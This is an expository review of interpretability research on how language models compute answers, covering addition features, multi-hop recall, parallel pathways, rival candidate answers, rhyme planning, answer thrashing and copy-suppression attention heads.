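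The answers themselves are harder to explain. With the "_6" input forced down, the model confidently answered 98, which looks like the last digit of 9 + 9 attached to the original tens digit. By the same logic, forcing down "_9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these digits. A feature's activation is never negative when the model runs normally, so there is no particular reason to expect correct arithmetic from the rest of the pathway when it is.

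Replacing a whole lookup feature gave a cleaner result. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "_6 + _9" feature active in texts with no plus sign, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998, which fits because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The lookup feature had little direct effect on the output here and acted mainly through the later "sum" features.

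The same kind of feature can also support a wrong answer. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features raise the logit of 9 and also feed the pathway that multiplies 9 by 3. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the pathway to 27.

### Why addition needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for a feature to read both numbers and respond directly to their sum. A short argument shows why it can't. Suppose a feature receives an input u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is active when u(a) + v(b) exceeds a threshold θ. To detect a sum of 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

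u(1) + v(4) > θ and u(2) + v(3) > θ

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2θ

At least one of the brackets must therefore exceed θ, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It holds for any choice of weights and applies to ordinary neurons too.

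A lookup feature avoids the constraint by responding to a single combination. Let u be 1 if the first number ends in 6, let v be 1 if the second ends in 9, and let each be 0 otherwise. If the feature is active only when u + v exceeds 1.5, both conditions must hold. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can take input from all ten combinations that produce a 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 6 and 9, and so on) and become active if any of them is present.

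The approximate pathway needs lookup features for the same reason. A feature could detect "the sum is above 90" in one step, with u(a) = a and v(b) = b, but detecting "near 92" requires both a lower and an upper limit, which a single threshold can't impose.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

Two other groups studied addition in open models with different methods, and their findings appear to conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the right answer's logit a little. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's range or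 to whether it is even. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation fitted at least one such rule.

When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. The remaining rules often still supported the right answer, and some neurons were not active on every problem their rule covered. Silencing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more.

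The model's mistakes also fit the idea that small contributions add up. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number a is close to

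helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and sine pair for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted to the model's activations, converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. Each pair puts the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, the angle depends only on the last digit.

According to the "Clock" account, models add numbers by adding these angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and they add up to 342°, the position of 95. The position on this second circle gives both digits, but an error of 10° shifts the answer by almost 3, whereas the same error on the circle with period 10 shifts the last digit by about 0.3.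 A model could therefore get the rough size from the circle with period 100 and the exact last digit from the circle with period 10, which is close to what the graph for 36+59 shows.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for the first number in a sum with the fitted helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used that number's real vector. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards mostly turn it into logits. The researchers suspect that the earlier MLPs combine the two numbers' helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step.

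Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why one found a collection of rules and the other an algorithm. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the circles, and a neuron that is active only near the peak of a wave with period 10 implements a last-digit rule. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

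Still, waves don't account for everything, since some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which these periods can't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods, partly because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. It's unclear whether one algorithm unites all the rules, but all three studies found that models compute partial results in parallel.

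### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The pathways for 36+59 each supply something the other lacks, but for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to the same answer, Austin. In the longer route, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Together, these features activate "say Austin" features, and both groups also raise Austin's logit directly. The shorter route is a direct edge from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, perhaps because the model has memorised an association between the two cities.

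Interventions on the longer route mostly went as the graph predicted. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, barely affected "say a capital", and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. Swapping the Texas features for California ones made it answer Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention. Hanna and colleagues later repeated the California swap on Gemma 2 2B.

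The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer. The Dallas features were still active, so the shortcut was presumably still adding to Austin's logit, but the swap outweighed it. Because the researchers could strengthen the swap until the answer changed, we can't tell from the result how much of the support for Austin normally comes through the shortcut.

Which of the two routes a part belongs to may also depend on how researchers label it. In the matching circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, the "Dallas" group includes one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. Moving such a neuron from the "Dallas" group to the "Texas" group would make it part of the two-step route instead of the shortcut.

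Models do not generally compose facts this reliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Although the models knew every fact involved, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-step questions from memory and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, which rules out memorised shortcuts, accuracy was at least 94% on questions with up to three steps.

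At six steps, Kimi's accuracy with invented names fell to 29%, and the other two models were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, the three models scored 36–71%. They could then use both the prompt and memory, so the gain is what we would expect if the two sources add up, though a behavioural test can't confirm that this happens inside the network.

A model can fail by working out the middle step and then making too little use of it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the right intermediate entity but later layers often didn't use it. Experiments by Patel and colleagues also suggest this, since doubling the middle-step features helped even on questions that Gemma 2 2B had got wrong.

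A model can also answer a combined question correctly while getting one of its component questions wrong, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls a shortcut. In the paper's interventions, direct recall mattered more for weaker models and harder questions, so the balance between the two routes in the Dallas graph may not hold for other questions or models.

### Michael Jordan's sport

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the small 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues found two main pathways to this answer. The words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The name activates features related to basketball, which raise basketball's logit and lower football's. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly reduced basketball's logit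 but had a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected if the pathways run in parallel.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, had already found much the same division in the attention heads of Pythia 2.8B. They sorted heads by how much of their effect on the right answer came from the subject of the sentence (the athlete) and how much from the relation ("plays the sport of"). "Subject heads" get at least ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation, and "relation heads" the reverse. Mixed heads draw on both, and MLPs also raise the logits of answers that fit the relation.

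The subject heads retrieve facts about the person whether or not the prompt asks for them. One of them raises the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads raise the logits of many sports and depend little on who the athlete is. Most of these mechanisms could not answer the question alone, but the right answer is the one whose logit they all raise.

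Invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and each pathway adds the following to their logits:

| Token | From "say a sport" | From "Michael Jordan" | Total | Probability with both | With "say a sport" alone | With "Michael Jordan" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | +2.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| football | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
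| NBA | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Basketball remains the top answer if we remove either pathway, so neither is necessary. But each contributes half of basketball's logit, and removing one would make the model far less confident. A researcher who looked only for parts whose removal changes the top answer would miss both pathways.

Which pathway looks more important depends on which answers we compare. The "Michael Jordan" pathway accounts for 2.5 of the 3.0 logit difference between basketball and football, while "say a sport" accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 difference between basketball and NBA. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the work on indirect objects in GPT-2 small for measuring only the difference between two names, Mary and John. That comparison isolates how the model chooses the right name but leaves out how it determines that the next word should be a name at all.

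### When no single pathway is necessary

The contributions of several pathways may add up to an answer that doesn't depend on any one of them. Because mechanisms often work in parallel like this, Ameisen and colleagues caution against judging whether a mechanism matters by whether the answer depends on it.

How well a model can do without one pathway depends partly on where the pathways meet. If they meet only at the logits, as in the invented example, each contributes regardless of the other. If they meet at an earlier feature with a threshold, that feature may activate only when both pathways are active. For example, a "_6 + _9" feature would be useless if it were active for 6 alone. Real graphs mix the two arrangements. The Texas and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" together, but each also directly affects Austin's logit.

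Most of the interventions on these three prompts can't settle which pathways are necessary, because they force features to negative values, which pushes against the answer as well as removing the pathway's support for it. The change from 95 to 98 shows that the last-digit pathway strongly influences the answer, but setting the same features to zero might have left it at 95. Nikankin and colleagues did set neurons to zero, and removing any one type of rule left most answers unchanged.

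A single fact can have more than one possible route. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for small sets of layers that were enough to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the vectors for the name through the chosen layers only. The layers in between received the vectors for another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were sufficient. They then searched for a second set, which could end later in the network, and found a different one for 80% of 2,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B.

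In Llama, the first set finished its computation around layer 5 of 32 on average, and the alternative set around layer 14. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the early part of one set could be joined to the later part of the other.

The alternatives found this way are routes the model *can* use when researchers block the usual one, similar to the backup components known from other circuits. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the later layers do this work in a normal run or are left over from training. The two pathways to "basketball" are both active when the model runs without intervention, so they are better evidence that an ordinary answer has several causes at once.

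## Rival answers held at the same time

Both pathways to "basketball" support the same word. Many traces also contain pathways that support different words, only one of which can come next. Such pathways are not necessarily competing hypotheses, because features can be active together for other reasons.

### A test for rivalry

Two computations are rivals on a prompt if they meet three conditions:

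1. Features or other parts of the network represent both of them.
2. They favour different outputs.
3. Weakening the one that leads brings the other's answer forward.

The third condition needs care because softmax guarantees that other answers become more probable when the top answer's logit falls. The result is informative only if the answer that replaces it is the one the second computation favours. Even then, it shows only that this answer was already in second place. To find out why it ranked second, a researcher has to weaken the second computation as well.

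Suppose one group of features adds 4 to the logit of token A and another adds 2 to the logit of token B. Without these features, both logits would be 0. Token C has a logit of 1 for unrelated reasons.

| Intervention | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| A's features set to zero | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A's and B's features set to zero | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

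Setting answer A's features to zero puts answer B in the lead. Setting B's features to zero as well removes that lead, so those features were responsible for B's original second place. If B had kept its lead, its support would have come from somewhere else.

An experiment that weakens the leader and strengthens the other candidate at the same time doesn't test the third condition, because it could succeed even if that candidate played no part in the original run. The test can also miss real rivals, since features that the leader completely suppresses fail the first condition.

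### Two diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case description of the pregnant patient mentioned earlier. She is 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for the one other symptom worth checking, the model gave the highest probabilities to visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

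The word "preeclampsia" doesn't occur in the prompt. The preeclampsia features got by far the most input from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure, and they activated features for two of its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the symptom features switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite. This is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis with active features.

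This case nearly passes the whole test. The model represents both diagnoses, and weakening the first makes it give an answer that fits the second. However, the link between the gallbladder features and appetite is inferred from medical knowledge, and many illnesses reduce appetite. Suppressing the gallbladder features as well would show whether the new answer depends on them. The case is also a single prompt with textbook symptoms, which Lindsey and colleagues present as a proof of concept.

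The other medical prompts are less clear. In one, a woman gets a severe headache at the gym, mostly at the back of her head, and the model suggests asking about neck stiffness. Features for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain, raise the logit of "neck". Features for meningitis symptoms are also active, although meningitis is not a likely diagnosis here.

There is little reason to call the meningitis features a rival hypothesis, although they look like a second one. The haemorrhage features, which supposedly represent the leading hypothesis, supply part of their input and so help activate them. A stiff neck is a symptom of both conditions, so the two groups of features don't clearly lead to different questions. The meningitis features may be active simply because medical texts often discuss the two conditions together.

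In another prompt, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from the ankle and breathing symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, receive only weak input from any symptom. Both groups raise the logit of "chest".

Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model produced the question about chest pain because the answer distinguishes the two conditions well, which is why a doctor might ask it, or merely because it had associated each condition with chest pain. The graph would look much the same either way. The test is based only on outputs and would classify the two diagnoses as cooperating. Finding out whether they compete would require tracing a prompt on which the model must name the diagnosis.

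### "Rabbit" and "habit"

A rhyming couplet provides a clearer pair of candidates. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found important features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning at the last word.

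When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". This passes the test more convincingly than the medical case, because the researchers had already identified "habit" in the graph and the word would not often end a line of verse by chance.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used a transition that suited "habit" instead. Suppressing both candidates and boosting a feature for "green" changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break.

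Lindsey and colleagues also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. This result shows that features at the line break can control how a line ends, but isn't evidence of rivalry, because the inserted word didn't have to be a candidate beforehand.

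Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems investigated. The dictionary may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan. Either way, two candidate words could be visible in at most about half of the poems.

### How planning changes with scale

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar plans in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to output that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the future word will fit.

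The simplest task requires the model to plan one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". "A" is much more common in English, and the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose it. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

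In the graphs, features for "accountant" are active before the article and promote features for saying "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts the model had got wrong made it more likely. Both effects appeared almost entirely on the "an" prompts. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the effects became much weaker. The planned word therefore influences the article largely through the intermediate features, not just because the vector for "accountant" points towards "an".

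A plan can also be active without determining the output. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly chose "a" instead of "an", some planning features were active, but far fewer than when they chose correctly. Strengthening those features made "an" more likely. The researchers identified features only for the plan, so although this looks like a contest between the plan and a general preference for the more common article, the models may choose "a" without any separate computation that favours it. Other features raise the logits of both articles.

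For couplets, by contrast, the largest model traced produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time when given 985 first lines, but mostly without choosing the last word in advance. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, from which it retrieves the rhyming sound.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the sound also acts as a plan by turning down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turning up those from another couplet. The larger models ended on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The intermediate words also changed, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. With the new rhyme features turned up, the model was just as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

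Qwen-3 therefore seems to carry a sound such as "-ayed" through the line, which leaves many words possible, while Haiku had two specific words active at the line break. But in a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that these features are the start of a planning ability that grows with scale. The comparison with Haiku isn't enough to confirm this, because the two studies also used different kinds of transcoder.

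### One set of features, two answers

"Rabbit" and "habit" have separate features, so researchers can weaken one word without directly weakening the other. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the "4 + 5" features support both 9 directly and 27 through multiplication, so weakening them reduces support for both answers. Features for the type of expression favour 27.

Suppose the "4 + 5" features add 2 to the logit of 9, and the pathway through multiplication adds 5 to the logit of 27. If each effect is proportional to the features' activation, halving the activation reduces these contributions to 1 and 2.5. The model still answers 27, but with less confidence. Weakening the features for the type of expression would be a better test. If the pathway to 27 depends on them, turning them off would leave 9 with the higher logit.

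The graph supports the first two conditions, since it contains both uses of the sum and they promote different numbers. Lindsey and colleagues say it suggests a general strategy, in which a model reuses one computation in several circuits and other features select among those circuits. Without intervening on the features for the type of expression, we can't tell whether 9 is a serious competitor or a minor side effect of computing an intermediate result.

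### Sentences with two readings

Some sentence openings allow two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if "the bill" is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Psycholinguists call a sentence a garden path sentence when its continuation fits the less expected reading. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used such sentences to test whether a model represents one reading or both. They studied Gemma 2 2B and, in more detail, the much smaller Pythia 70M.

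They searched the models' sparse autoencoders for features that affected the choice between the two continuations. In the upper layers, these included detectors for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. An object detector active on "bill" makes the comma more likely, while a subject detector active there makes "was" more likely. Other influential features, including one for the word "the", had no obvious connection to either reading.

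On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. If the model had represented only one reading per sentence, the two averages could not add up to more than 100%, so features for both readings must have been active together on at least some sentences. Hanna and Mueller also trained separate classifiers to recover the grammatical relation between the verb and the noun from the model's activations. The classifiers gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they performed poorly.

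The researchers then switched Pythia to the other reading by setting the subject detectors at "bill" to a high value and the object detectors there to zero, and by moving the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Pythia then preferred "was" to the comma. The opposite changes made it prefer a full stop in sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where it normally preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

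These interventions show that the features influence the choice, but they don't satisfy the third condition, because they strengthen one reading while removing the other. Setting only the leading reading's features to zero would be a cleaner test. The circuits also reproduced the model's preference poorly, scoring 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other, where 1 is an exact match.

A model that holds two readings doesn't necessarily compare them. After complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", Gemma 2 2B answered questions about what had happened with 71% and 83% accuracy on the two sentence types. The features it used for these answers hardly overlapped with the features for the two readings, and changing the features for the readings had little effect on the answers. Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. They found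 good evidence that the models represent both readings, but no evidence of a mechanism that treats them as alternatives and decides between them.

### Stored facts against the prompt

A different kind of conflict arises when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In the prompts about Apple and Google, Ortu and colleagues tried to make the model favor the correct word over the false one it could copy from the prompt. They took two of the attention heads that lower the false word's logit and multiplied their attention to that word by five. This changed only two of GPT-2 small's 33,264 attention values, but it raised the share of cases in which the correct word beat the false one from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, changing three values raised it from 30% to 50%.

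This meets the third condition in a limited way. The intervention weakens the copied word without directly strengthening the fact, as the test requires. However, the researchers compared the probabilities of only two words, so lowering one far enough will always make the other more probable by comparison, even if the model would output a third word. The rise in both words' logits through the layers is better evidence that both mechanisms were running.

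In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran a stricter version of the experiment by letting the model write its answer freely. They told the model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Pairing 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals gave them nearly 63,000 prompts. Pythia 1.4B answered with the true capital 43% of the time and with the prompt's capital 26% of the time.

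The researchers then looked for attention heads that consistently favoured one answer over the other, and found one in layer 15 that favoured the true capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86% and lowered the share of true capitals to 4%, even though the model could have written anything. Of the experiments on facts and context, this one best meets the third condition, though removing the head might have had a smaller effect than reversing its output.

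Getting the model to give the true capital more often was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be in its MLPs.

Training also affects which answer wins. The true capital won more often when the country was common in the training text. A false capital won less often if it was common there, so models were less likely to output Beijing as the false answer than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models relied more on memory in both studies. Ortu and colleagues also found that the true answer won more often when the true and false words were similar in meaning, reaching almost 45% for the most similar pairs in Pythia 6.9B.

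The head in layer 15 mostly promotes geographical words, so it is not a general switch between memory and context. When Yu and colleagues applied the same intervention to questions on other topics, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from context, and more that were neither. Newer models may not have such heads. The reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. Recall and copying can still compete in such a model, but a researcher would have to weaken many parts at once to show it.

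### Answer thrashing

In all these cases, the model outputs only a word or short phrase, and the competition takes place before it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, describes a conflict that continued through a long stretch of written reasoning. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers to the same problem, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one example, it repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 cm² but kept writing 48, and wrote that it was doing so by accident. In its final answer, it derived 24 and then gave 48.

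Anthropic often saw this on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. In the triangle problem, the correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. According to the company, the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its reasoning.

Two interpretability methods support part of this account. An attribution graph for "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle described the activations at a token in the problem statement as a classic geometry problem with the standard answer 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48. Neither method can show where a memory came from, so the evidence that a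 wrong label caused it comes from the training data.

This case has not been shown to meet all three conditions. The "say 48" feature represents one answer and the written reasoning repeatedly produces the other, so they support different outputs. But Anthropic reports no intervention on the feature, so we don't know whether turning it down would have let the model write 24. The conflict resembles the one in the prompts about capitals, where an answer from training competes with an answer in the preceding text, except that here the model wrote the preceding text itself.

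Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. The newer model also thrashed when no answer had been wrongly labelled, for example over variable names in code. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences in general, including wrong answers. It estimates that about 0.01% of the newer model's training transcripts contained thrashing, around 70% less than in the training of Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered but occasionally gave up and returned an empty list.

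## Attention heads and neurons that lower an output's probability

Some attention heads and neurons directly lower the probability of the leading token, even when that token is correct. The best-studied examples are two attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### Heads that write against the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

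The researchers looked for heads that directly affect the answer by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced Mary's lead over John. These "name mover" heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. Replacing the contributions of two other heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10, increased Mary's lead, so in a normal run these heads reduce the correct answer's lead.

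These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but their OV circuits suppress those names instead of promoting them. When a name mover attends to a name, that name is among the five tokens it promotes most in over 95% of cases, while for negative name movers it is among the five tokens they suppress most in 98% of cases. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads might help the model "hedge" against being confidently wrong, but they had only studied one type of sentence.

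### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what head 10.7, which they call L10H7, does on ordinary web text. They found that its main role has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, including "war", more probable.

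The puzzle about names is a special case of copy suppression. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers the logit for "Mary", but not by enough to change the answer. Copy suppression would also explain why some heads lowered "Google" in the iPhone prompts.

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. They first calculated how attending to a single token would change the logits. For 84.7% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then looked at where the head would attend if the residual stream contained a strong prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token earlier in the text.

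GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them as outputs, so the head might simply be matching identical words. To test this, the researchers replaced the vector for a predicted token with the vector for that token as an input. The match became much weaker, so the head seems to respond to predictions.

It also suppresses related forms of a word. In a text about "private prisons", for example, it lowers "prison".

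### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with an average. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token itself. They then compared the model's output with its normal output using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

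effect explained = 1 − D_copy / D_removed

D_copy is the average divergence when the head can only suppress copies. D_removed is the divergence when the head's direct effect on the logits is replaced with its average. D_copy was 23.1% of D_removed, so copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect.

The researchers describe copy suppression as "at least 76.9%" of L10H7's role, but the figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they ignored whether the loss went up or down on each token. The KL test also seems fairly lenient, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on at least some versions of it, although L10H7 scored highest.

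The test also keeps the head's real attention weights. Recalculating attention from the predicted token alone recovered only 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression therefore describes the head's main behavior better than it explains when that behavior occurs.

### Why suppression can reduce the loss

A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A head that lowers a likely token's probability increases the loss whenever that token is correct. It can still reduce the average loss if the earlier layers give likely tokens too much probability.

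Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.6, "war" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.2. A head then lowers the logit of "love" by 2.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after | Change in loss if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.60 | 0.17 | +1.27 |
| war | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.73 |
| any other token | 0.20 in total | 0.42 in total | −0.73 |

The head reduces the average loss if "love" is correct less than about 37% of the time in such contexts, but would increase it if "love" really were correct 60% of the time.

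L10H7 reduces GPT-2 small's average loss, but it hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. The 5% of cases where it has the largest effect account for half of its benefit. McDougall and colleagues sampled from these cases and found that 80% were copy suppression.

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a copy-suppressing head might form during training. It might reduce overconfidence in general, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or counteract a tendency to repeat the current token that comes from using one matrix for inputs and outputs. The third reason can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. To test the second, the researchers suggested checking whether copy-suppressing heads form as other heads start copying.

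### Copying develops first

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved versions of Pythia models from throughout training, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Early in training, the models got worse at the task. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 32% of the time, although it was still improving at predicting ordinary text. Nine other training runs of the same model had a similar dip.

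At this stage, some heads already copied the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name, the models shifted towards the right name. When they changed the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence of copying.

In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, one head suppresses the repeated name more than any other. During the dip, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name and barely affected the name's logit. A thousand steps later, the attention had risen to 85%, and by the end of training it was 93%.

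Copying this one head's fully trained weights into the early model raised its accuracy to 69%. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the total improvement by the end of training. In the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, the same change gave 68% and 41% of the improvement.

This order fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying, but Dahiya and Blondin didn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. They also chose the head whose removal most damaged the right answer, so their method favoured a suppressor that helps the model. That head lowers the probability of the wrong name, while the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the probability of the right one.

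Copy suppression can also develop where it can't correct an earlier head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found it in tiny models trained to sort lists, where the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and so can't read its output. Suppression in these models seems to make a small adjustment to the copying head that slightly lowers the loss.

### Features and neurons in the last layers

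Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain features that lower the probability of the likely answer. In the Dallas example, the "say Austin" features raise Austin's logit, but Lindsey and colleagues found another late feature that typically activates just before "Austin" and strongly lowers that logit. They found a similar feature for "rabbit" in the rhyming couplet. Such features are common in the graphs but prominent only in late layers.

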